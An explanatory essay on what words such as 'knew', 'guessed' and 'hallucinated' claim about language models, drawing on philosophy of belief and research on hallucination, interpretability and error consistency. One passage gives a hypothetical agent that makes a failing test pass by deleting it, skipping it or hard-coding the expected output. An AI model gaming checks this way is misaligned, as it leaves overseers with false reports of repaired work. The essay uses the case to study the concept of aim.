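# Mental-State Words for Language Models: What “Decided”, “Made a Mistake” and “Got Confused” Commit a Speaker To

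## What a language model is, and what a mental-state description of one can claim

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such programs, and people mostly explain what they do with the words they use for one another, such as "knew the answer", "guessed", "decided" and "got confused". A mental-state description is a sentence that explains or reports behaviour with a word for a state of mind.

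People were asking whether such sentences can be true of machines decades before language models existed, and careful people still disagree. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" are philosophically loaded and tempt people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) defends the opposite default, that scientists who ascribe a degree of confidence to a model mean it literally and back the ascription with measurements. Some of this disagreement is about machines, but much of it is about what the sentences claim, which is hard to work out without knowing roughly how a model produces text.

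### How the text comes about

The program works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a whole word but sometimes part of a word, a digit or a comma. It turns the tokens so far into numbers, passes the numbers through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability that i comes next is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. The operator sets T, the "temperature". The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring token rather than spreading across the others. The network is the trained program that computes these probabilities from the text.

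A separate step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds. If the network gives "12" a probability of 0.7 and "30" a probability of 0.3 where a number is due, the same question asked in new conversations will produce "12" about seven times out of ten. A person who sees only one reply therefore learns little about those probabilities.

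The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. In pre-training, developers adjust the network's internal settings until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that accurate prediction takes more than familiarity with common phrases. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the procedure for long multiplication, and continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants requires some model of what each of them knows and wants. The resulting network can already serve as a crude chatbot if a developer lays out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and has the network complete the Assistant's lines. In post-training, developers adjust the settings further on dialogues like these, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies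 and discouraging harmful or false ones. The network still generates text one token at a time.

An agent is a language model with tools attached. Software around the model scans its output for requests written in a fixed format, such as a request to search a database or delete a file. The software carries out each request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps for hundreds of steps. When an agent deletes a file, the model has written a command, another program has executed it, and a person has given that program permission to delete files.

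### Three things "it" can refer to

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic distinguish between the network, the Assistant (the character whose lines the network generates), and the product that a company deploys, with its instructions, databases and tools. In everyday talk, "the model" can mean any of the three, and whether a mental-state description is true can depend on which one the speaker means.

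Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot for the gate. The chatbot replies with gate 12, but the airline had moved the flight to gate 30 an hour earlier, and the traveller misses it. The traveller complains, "It knew the gate had changed." The complaint is true of the product in the sense in which a company's files can be said to know things, because the product's database held the new number. But if the software never looked up the record, nothing in the text that reached the network mentioned gate 30, and the complaint is false of the network. It is also false of the Assistant, a character who simply gave out an old gate number.

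In a variant of this story, the software did look up the record, so the network's input contained the new gate. But the airline's instructions were to quote only what is printed on the boarding pass, and the reply is "Your boarding pass shows gate 12." Whether the Assistant, as a character, knew about the new gate is a separate question. The rest of the conversation may not settle it, just as a novel may leave open whether a butler is ignorant or discreet.

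The same distinction applies to errors. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50 °C, the author may have wanted an ignorant character, or may have been ignorant too. Marks and colleagues compare chatbots' well-known miscounting of the r's in "strawberry" to the second case, because the network itself lacks the correct count. They think it is fraught to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with Linda and David. They are unsure, however, how much of a chatbot's behaviour the character accounts for, and whether the network might have some agency of its own. "The Assistant knew" is therefore safer to write than "the network knew", but it may leave out part of the cause.

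### Four readings of one sentence

In the second version of the story, the sentence "It knew the gate had changed" is about the chatbot that wrote "Your boarding pass shows gate 12."

On the behavioural reading, the sentence means only that the chatbot's outputs fit the pattern that the word "knew" names. One could test this by asking in fresh conversations whether the boarding pass is up to date, how long the walk from security takes, or which café is nearest to the gate. If the replies remain consistent with gate 30, the sentence is true on this reading, despite the reply that misled the traveller. Its truth depends on coherence, which researchers can measure by checking how well the outputs fit together within one answer, across related questions and across repeated runs.

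The internal-state reading adds the claim that some state inside the network represents that the gate has changed and helps cause the output. That state may be why the reply uses the guarded wording "your boarding pass shows" instead of "your gate is". Establishing this claim requires evidence from inside the network, because "gate 30" can appear in the input without the network using it.

Someone who says "it knew" may also mean that the model felt something in knowing, such as certainty, or unease at holding back. This is the experiential reading, and there is no agreed test for it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, expects the disagreement to last, because any test will rest on assumptions about consciousness that the other side can reasonably reject. A chatbot's own reports of feeling are weak evidence. Marks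 and colleagues think emotional language likely appears because the network predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would express. They also cite a Claude model, running a vending business, that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Since a network can produce that sentence when there is no blazer, it can presumably also produce "I feel uneasy" when it feels no unease. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) holds that ordinary practice gives some defeasible grounds for ascribing knowledge, belief and desire to language models, but that ascribing consciousness calls for more caution.

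The traveller may also be making an accusation rather than theorising. On this responsibility reading, the sentence is about who is answerable for the missed flight. The relevant evidence is who wrote the instruction about boarding passes, whether anyone tested it, and what the airline had promised its customers. A complaint against the airline could be fair in the first version of the story, where the new gate never reached the network. The wording also carries a risk, because making "it" the subject leaves out the people who wrote the instruction.

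Even for humans, one of these readings can be true while another is false. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, argues that the beliefs people ascribe to one another in daily life and the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs can each occur without the other, and that nobody should treat them as the same thing.

### Looking inside the network

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have four common ways to study them.

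A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover a fact from the activations, such as whether the input reports a gate change. If the probe succeeds on texts outside its training data, the activations contain that information, but the information may not affect what the network does next.

The logit lens applies the network's last step directly to the activations from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. This yields a ranking of candidate next tokens partway through the computation, so a researcher can see whether "30" was ahead before "12" overtook it. The rankings from early layers are often hard to interpret, because those layers need not store information in the format that the last step uses.

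A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that researchers have matched to a concept. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second program that breaks this activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. They then look at which texts activate each pattern.

Steering means changing a network's internal activity while it runs to see whether the output changes. Marks and colleagues describe features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on text in which humans show those traits, and that produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers inject them. Of the four methods, only steering directly tests whether a state helps cause an output, which is half of what a speaker claims under the internal-state reading.

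Finding a concept in a network is also not enough to show that it has a belief. The philosopher David Chalmers, as The Decoder reported, separates the search for concepts such as "bridge" from the search for attitudes such as "the bridge is red" or "I want to win". An active "gate change" feature would not show whether the network represents the gate as changed or merely represents the topic of gate changes. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further and argue that methods which map internal patterns onto words like "belief" are too fragile to rely on unless they are grounded in behaviour. They have a point, because researchers choose the label for a feature by looking at texts and outputs, so behavioural evidence is already part of the finding. Internal evidence can add to behavioural evidence, and can sometimes overturn a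 hasty reading of it, but cannot replace it.

### When would the sentence be true?

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, proposed two tests that are still hard to improve on. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair it. McCarthy used his own heating system as an example. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that they were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither did. The downstairs controller had tried to shut off the flow but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Descriptions like these also help the airline's engineers find a fault. They would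 check the look-up software if told "it didn't know", and the instructions if told "it knew, but had instructions to quote the boarding pass".

McCarthy argued that ascribing mental states to a program can be useful because even a complete listing of its code may be of little help. The program's state at a given moment is usually not observable, a full simulation may be far too slow, and a fault may be easier to find by looking for a false belief than by going through the code. He thought such ascriptions were most straightforward for simple devices like thermostats and most useful for things whose structure people know very incompletely. Language models are an odd example of the second kind, since their developers have every number in the network but understand only a little of how the numbers work together.

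McCarthy proposed judging a machine's beliefs together rather than one by one. He imagined a function B(s, p) that determines whether a machine in state s believes sentence p, and he gave criteria for a good B. The beliefs it assigns should include their obvious consequences, change sensibly as information comes in, and be as consistent as possible. They should make the machine's behaviour look reasonable given its goals, and they should include what it asserts unless there is reason to ascribe a goal that involves lying. B should also be economical, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. The simplest B gives a thermostat only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. A slightly richer version would give it one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, but still none about unrelated matters such as who won the battle of Waterloo.

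He was also wary of defining beliefs by behaviour alone, because one mental state can keep another from showing. He gave the example of thinking someone thick-headed but being too polite to say so. The boarding-pass reply is the same kind of case, and someone who looked only at that reply would conclude that the chatbot knew nothing.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) explains belief almost entirely in terms of prediction. It describes three ways to predict what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance calculates the system's behaviour from its physical make-up. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and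 predicts that it will act accordingly. For a chatbot, the physical stance requires billions of multiplications per token, which is impractical for a traveller. The design stance gives some useful warnings, for instance that a network trained on human writing will tend to produce things humans often write. But to predict how the chatbot will answer a traveller who asks about a connection, most people will assume that it is trying to help and has the new gate number, and their predictions will usually be right.

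Dennett's thesis is that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He argues that this does not make everything a believer. We could describe a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, but he excludes it because the description predicts nothing that people could not already predict. He also holds that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is a matter of fact. Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics would still miss something real if they did not see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

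Two parts of Dennett's argument matter particularly for language models. The first is that predictive success requires something of a system's internal structure. A bare thermostat's "beliefs" could equally be about the water in a tank or the speed of a train, since one can connect the device to either. Adding eyes, facts about geography and a way to buy fuel rules out more and more of these reinterpretations, but it also requires a much more complicated interior. The second is that where people contradict or deceive themselves, the strategy gives no stable verdict, and Dennett holds that there is then no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts Dennett's criterion and encounters this limit, because a change of context easily alters what a language model appears to believe, and models readily take the description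 of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Dennett's own account therefore implies that on some topics there is no definite belief to find.

Schwitzgebel's superficialism also treats belief as a pattern of surface dispositions. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think a little less of a friend who buys a pair. Belief is like extraversion in this respect. Some brain mechanism underlies extraversion, but the pattern of dispositions makes a person an extravert. In Schwitzgebel's preferred version, however, the surface includes conscious experience, so a machine that feels nothing is at best an in-between case. He therefore offers a second notion for machines, belief*, which doesn't require experience. A language model believes* something if it consistently outputs it when asked, brings it in where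 it is relevant, rarely denies it or claims ignorance, draws the straightforward conclusions from it, and stays with it unless new evidence arrives.

In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The reply named iron, gave it the atomic number 27, listed the elements in order, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. This was too unstable to count as a belief* about cobalt, whereas the claim that Paris is the capital of France was stable enough to qualify. Models have improved a great deal since, so the cobalt example may not apply to current ones, but the test still does. The view that belief requires experience is a minority position. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), most theories posit no necessary link between belief and consciousness, and language agents already have beliefs under the viable theories based on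 behaviour and its interpretation.

Representationalists think a belief is something in the head, such as a sentence in an inner language of thought, so no amount of suitable behaviour is enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations together with dispositions to act, and find the data on language models suggestive but not decisive. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that even if a network represents the world, its representations need not be beliefs, because a belief is defective when it is false, and not every representation is defective when false. To continue the story of Linda and David, for example, the network has to represent Linda's mistaken trust in David, but nobody would want to say that the network shares it. The internal-state reading requires less than these theories do. It requires a state with the right content and a causal role, and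 leaves open whether that state is a belief.

Schwitzgebel replies to the representationalists that people care about what others will do, feel and infer, and care about inner architecture only so far as it supports those things. Suppose your friend Trina believes that a pair of dungarees is hideous, and your friend Jordan, whose inner workings differ, merely "schmelieves" it. You would soon want a word for what they share. This argument is persuasive when only a person's reactions matter, as in choosing a birthday present. It is less persuasive when a system needs repair, where McCarthy's second test applies, because two chatbots with the same record of replies may need different fixes.

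Fintan Mallory doubts that the sentence is literally true. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that a chatbot's outputs have no literal meaning because they are produced without any intention to communicate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) have since defended that premise in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Mallory thinks people who talk to chatbots play a game of make-believe in which the text is a prop. Often they play it to learn about the real world, as one learns where Crotone is by treating Italy as a boot. On this account, "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false but true in the game, and it is a good way to find out when the film starts. Joseph Weizenbaum thought a secretary was deluded when she asked him to leave the room while she typed to his early chatbot ELIZA, but Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than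 a theatregoer who cries at a death on stage.

On this account, "it knew the gate had changed" can be true of the Assistant in the way that things are true of Sherlock Holmes. Mallory leaves aside whether the network contains representations, so fictionalism about the character is compatible with an internal-state claim about the network. As *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* points out, the comparison with fiction is obviously weak in one respect, because a chatbot, unlike Frodo, responds to the user's particular words. That essay instead calls the chatbot a virtual entity, as real as the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Mallory can accept that the software has real effects. But truth in a game does not by itself explain why the chatbot produced one reply and not another. That explanation has to come from the network and whatever model of the character it contains.

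Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes to set the dispute aside. He holds that the systems people talk to are at least quasi-agents, each tied to the thread of a particular conversation, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that the gate has changed if a suitable scheme can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief. Some philosophers offer this definition, word for word, as a theory of belief, but Chalmers offers it as a stipulation and leaves open whether the belief is real. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the apartment.

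Critics object that the prefix "quasi-" only postpones the question of whether a chatbot has real beliefs. They add that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions fitted to a context than like a psychology. Chalmers replies to the second objection that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, and that current models have one. He could simply accept the first. Most philosophers reject the theory that interpretable behaviour is enough for belief, and that dispute will not end soon. Meanwhile, an engineer needs to know whether a coding agent takes itself to be writing for Linux or Windows, because the two require different commands. The engineer could avoid mental words by listing output constraints, which specify the outputs the agent gives in each context. But "It quasi-believes it is on Linux" is shorter,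 and it predicts the agent's next command whichever theory of belief is correct.

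## “It hallucinated” or “it guessed”: one question asked many times

A quasi-belief is useful because it predicts what a system will output next. Some answers don't predict what the system will output when asked the same question again. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three separate attempts, it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

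Most people would say that the model hallucinated. They could also say that it confabulated, guessed, or had a false belief about the date, and these are different claims.

### What each word implies

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. Taken literally, "it hallucinated" therefore needs the experiential reading, which three wrong dates don't support. *Just noise in the neurons* objects that the word implies a model has senses, or an inner world that happens to be defective. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but define it as a plausible falsehood, and they point out that it has little in common with the human experience. Specialists can use the word this way without harm, but it still suggests a disturbed mind to everyone else.

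Psychiatrists say that patients confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with something invented, with no intention to deceive and usually without noticing. "Confabulated" fits better than "hallucinated" because it doesn't imply perception. It still implies sincerity, though, because the patient takes the invention for a memory. "Guessed" suggests that the guesser has weak grounds and would admit it if asked. "Believed wrongly" implies a standing commitment to one particular date.

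Asking again helps to tell a belief from a guess. Someone who believes that Kalai was born on 3 July will give that date each time, while someone who is guessing may well pick another. DeepSeek gave three dates in three attempts, which favours "guessed" over "believed", at least on the behavioural reading. If it had given 03-07 every time, "it believed" would have been the better first description.

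It would only have been a first description, because an answer that never changes can still be a guess. At the lowest temperature, the software always outputs the top-scoring token, so even a nearly flat spread of probabilities would give the same date every time. People can also guess consistently. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, recalls filling in bubble C on school tests whenever he didn't know the answer.

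Alexander wants to replace "hallucinations" with "shameless guesses". He argues that a pupil who knows nothing about the cotton gin could still write a confident essay crediting it to Thomas Edison, with a tiny chance of being right. Embarrassment stops most pupils from doing this, but models have none. He first planned to call such answers lies, but friends talked him out of it because the model isn't holding back a better answer. They were right, because a lie has to differ from what the speaker takes to be true, and in the birthday case nobody has shown that DeepSeek took a different answer to be true.

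The choice of word also affects who gets the blame. *Worth Reading* (2026), a networking blog's post on Alexander's essay, calls "hallucination" a marketing masterstroke, since people are often not responsible for their hallucinations, whereas everyone knows who is responsible for a shameless guess. This point about the responsibility reading is only partly right, because "it guessed" still blames the model, when a company chose how to train it.

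### Why training and grading reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace the wrong dates to both phases of training. Their argument about pre-training starts from an easier task than writing, which is to sort plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Suppose that half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

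err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own outputs that are wrong, err_sort is its error rate as a sorter, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small. Pre-training tends to make δ small too, because otherwise a model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. This leaves roughly err ≥ 2 × err_sort, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones.

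Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a person's birthday in training can't work it out from other people's. The proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears often in the training text.

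Some errors occur even when the question contains all the information needed to answer it. When the same researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. Counting the letters is difficult because the word reaches the network as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. "It guessed" is less apt here than for the birthday, since the wrong answers cluster and the model lacks a method rather than a fact.

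Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model that it will lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points, and a model with an even chance of being right loses four points on average by answering.

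This account makes "guessed" a good description of the behaviour that the grading encourages, but it doesn't establish that anything in the network represents the answer as a guess. Alexander's claim that training never punishes a wrong guess goes further than the account supports. The tests don't punish wrong guesses, but pre-training does penalise the network for giving low probability to the token that actually came next.

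An experiment could also use the scoring rule, by asking for the birthday again and stating the nine-point penalty. If DeepSeek then said "I don't know" instead of giving dates, that would favour "guessed", because people also stop guessing when the penalty is high. But its behaviour in the original test doesn't fit the comparison with a calculating pupil well, because the prompt had already said to answer only if it knew, and it answered anyway.

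### Features that mark a name as known

Perhaps it answered because something in the network had marked the question as one it could answer. People would then say "it thought it knew", and there is some evidence from inside a model for sentences like that. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation and traced which features influenced which. They then altered those features in the original network to see whether the output changed as predicted.

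Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer factual questions by default. When the input contains a familiar name, "known entity" features activate and suppress this default, so the model answers. If those features activate for a name about which the model has stored little else, they still suppress the default, and the model makes something up.

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already used sparse autoencoders to find similar patterns, which respond to whether the network recognises an athlete or a film. The researchers could make a model refuse questions about things it did recognise by steering these patterns. They describe this as a kind of self-knowledge. The model therefore has a state with a certain content, and changing that state changes the output, as the internal-state reading requires.

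However, "it took the name for one it knew" is closer to the evidence than "it thought it knew", though clumsier. The state concerns the name, and a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has stored a birthday or that its facts are correct. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a report on a small Google model, describes the model placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering worked on this wrong answer too.

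"Confabulated" could still be the right word. Kalai's name is on many research papers, so it could plausibly activate features of this sort in DeepSeek-V3 even if the training text never gave his birthday. The network would then treat the question as answerable while spreading its probability over many dates, much like a patient who is sure of having a memory but produces a different one each day. This is a guess about DeepSeek-V3, since these experiments were on other models.

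This mechanism may not be general. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tools gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming to know how common they are. *Abstention geometry* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline. A model like that could answer a question while representing it as unanswerable, and it would then be false to say "it thought it knew".

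### Measuring how consistent the errors are

Three dates are enough to show that answers vary, but not to measure how much. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally collected at least 30 runs per question. They wanted to find out whether capable systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To do so they split a model's error on each question into two parts:

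error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 when a model makes the same error every time, and it approaches 1 when nearly all the error comes from variance.

In a constructed example, two models each answer the same four-option question 30 times. Option A is correct, and each model chooses it 6 times. The first model chooses B in its other 24 runs, while the second chooses B, C and D 8 times each. We write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance from the correct answer is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

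| | Same wrong option 24 times | Wrong options 8, 8 and 8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27) |
| Total error | 24/30 × 2 = 1.60 | 24/30 × 2 = 1.60 |
| Bias² | 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 | 0.8² + 3 × 0.267² ≈ 0.85 |
| Variance | 1.60 − 1.28 = 0.32 | 1.60 − 0.85 ≈ 0.75 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.32/1.60 = 0.20 | 0.75/1.60 ≈ 0.47 |

Both models would score 20% on accuracy, but anyone who read the runs would say that the first model believes the answer is B and the second is guessing.

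Error-incoherence also depends on how often a model is right. A third model that chose A 27 times and B 3 times would have an error-incoherence of 0.90, even though its wrong answer is always B. A model that is never right cannot get above 0.5, however much its answers vary, and the three birthdays come out at 0.33. So for a single question, the comparison is only fair between models of similar accuracy, and it helps to look at the wrong answers too.

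Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of the formula based on logarithms of probabilities, but they found the same overall pattern with squared error and with simple right-or-wrong scoring. They took questions from GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes reported software bugs, and recorded which of the software's tests passed after each attempt. In addition, they asked the models questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family from China. All of these date from 2025, so the measurements cover a generation of models that the leading companies have since replaced.

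Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those tend to be the harder questions, so difficulty alone might have explained the pattern. To check, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, with about the same accuracy. The researchers found the same result on SWE-bench when they counted actions instead of words.

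When the researchers gave the models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning may not itself make a model erratic. An unusually long run may be a sign that something has already gone wrong, as when a person who is lost takes longer to get home. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism, but they confirmed that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged.

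Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions, but the effect of size on the consistency of their errors depended on difficulty. On the easy groups, the remaining errors became more consistent as size increased, which looks more like a fixed false belief. On the hardest group, they became less consistent, which looks more like guessing, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small networks trained to imitate a step-by-step search for a minimum, bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

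They therefore expect advanced systems doing difficult work to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about reasoning length. They think the training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified for the tasks they used, and they acknowledge that bias could dominate where the objective is badly specified. Those are the cases where people would most want to know whether "it was aiming at something else" is true.

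### From “glitch” to “belief”, and where consistency misleads

People already choose their words roughly by how consistent the answers are. If a strange answer turns up once in thirty runs, they call it a glitch. If the wrong answers scatter, they say the model is guessing, and if one wrong answer keeps coming back, they say the model believes it. "Glitch" is the least accurate because it suggests a malfunction, when the software is supposed to draw an unlikely token now and then. *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) similarly argues that false statements are a by-product of the design rather than an accident.

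"Aim" requires a different sort of consistency, in which the result stays the same while the route changes. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails a test. In one run it deletes the test, in another it tells the software to skip it, and in a third it writes the expected output directly into the program. The commands have little in common, but each time the test stops failing and the program remains unrepaired. "It was aiming to get rid of the failure" predicts the fourth run better than any list of commands would. Whether these runs count as consistent, and therefore what error-incoherence score they get, depends on whether one compares commands or results.

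Consistency can't be enough for belief, however, because a lookup table is perfectly consistent. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of answers to fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. If someone types the wrong symbol for gold into the database, the system will give that wrong answer in thirty runs out of thirty, for an error-incoherence of 0. Nobody would say that it had a false belief about gold.

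The table fails as soon as one asks a related question. It returns "I don't know" for "Which metal has this symbol?" and even for a slight rewording of the original question. A person who believes that Kalai was born on 3 July will also say that he was born in summer, that his birthday is the day before American Independence Day, and that a birthday card posted in October would be late. Repeating one question cannot test for these related answers.

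### Consistency across related questions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply the same idea inside the network. They look for a way the network marks sentences as true or false, and give four conditions for treating it as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

They use "accuracy" to mean that the marking should mostly be right on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. This matters even when the topic is error, because one can only recognise a false belief against a background of true ones. If a pattern of activity marked truths and falsehoods about equally often, there would be no reason to read it as "true". Someone who says "It believed the birthday was 3 July" is therefore claiming that a state which generally tracks the truth was wrong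 about this date.

A probe can easily be accurate without detecting truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one that separated true sentences from false ones very well, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probe had been detecting something other than truth.

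That is a failure of coherence, the condition closest to the questions about summer and October. If the network marks a sentence as true, it should also mark its paraphrases as true and its negation as false. It should mark "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true exactly when it marks both halves as true. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence is not enough on its own. "Most Westerners believe it" may pass the same tests as "it is true", so a probe that relies on coherence could be detecting either.

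Uniformity requires the same marking to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. There is some evidence against it, as other researchers have found that the direction separating true from false shifts between plain and negated sentences about cities. Use requires the network to draw on the marking when it produces text. Suppose a researcher alters the marking on "umbrellas help keep people dry" and asks the model whether to take an umbrella or a newspaper out into the rain. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using the marking. The lookup table most clearly fails this last condition, since none of its entries influences its other answers.

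According to Friedman and Duede, a state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. It might be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating something as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A lawyer can accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Acceptance varies with the stakes and the setting, while belief stays stable across them and responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect the difference. The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues could again help, because a date that the model gives under lenient marking but withdraws when errors lose nine points behaves like something it accepted for the occasion.

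### Do models fall below the threshold for belief?

Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that some inconsistency is built into language models. He considers a network whose probabilities are perfectly consistent. A and B cannot both be true, and the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for "Is A true?", 0.4 for "Is B true?" and 0.8 for "Is A or B true?". If the software always outputs the more likely word, the answers are no, no and yes, which contradict one another. Drawing words at random according to their probabilities is worse, because the model will then sometimes answer "Is A true?" differently when asked again.

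Some philosophers Goldstein mentions would not hold this against the model, because they think that people, too, may assert and believe whatever answer they find most likely. If they are right, belief is a kind of best guess, and the line between "guessed" and "believed" is not sharp for humans either. Goldstein replies that this leniency does not extend to action, and turns to bets.

Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the network assigns probabilities to three views about their chances. It gives probability 0.4 to the view that they are 30% and 40%, 0.3 to the view that they are 10% and 20%, and 0.3 to the view that they are 20% and 10%. It outputs the most likely answer to each question, so it gives 30% for A and 40% for B. But the second and third views both imply a 30% chance of "A or B", and their combined probability is 0.6, so it gives 30% for "A or B". Suppose it then trades at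 those prices in bets that pay $100. It buys A for $30, buys B for $40, and sells "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so it is certain to lose $40. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person with the same doubts would average the three views to get 21%, 25% and 46%, and would avoid a guaranteed loss.

A model's preferences can be circular for the same reason. It may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and pay a small fee for each swap.

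Most theories of belief require a minimum of coherence, and Goldstein suspects that models fall below it. He grants that people are inconsistent too, but he thinks a person can still be described as mostly acting on beliefs and desires, with some noise or a particular bias added. A model's lapses, in his view, come from its normal operation, which is to follow token probabilities, and those probabilities explain its output better than beliefs do.

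This last step is the weakest. Token probabilities explain why a model output "30%", but not why the network made "30%" likely, and often the reason will be something the network represents about A. An explanation that cites beliefs competes with an explanation of those probabilities, not with the probabilities themselves. How often the inconsistency occurs also matters a great deal. Goldstein leaves that open, but suggests a benchmark to compare the rate in models with the rate in people.

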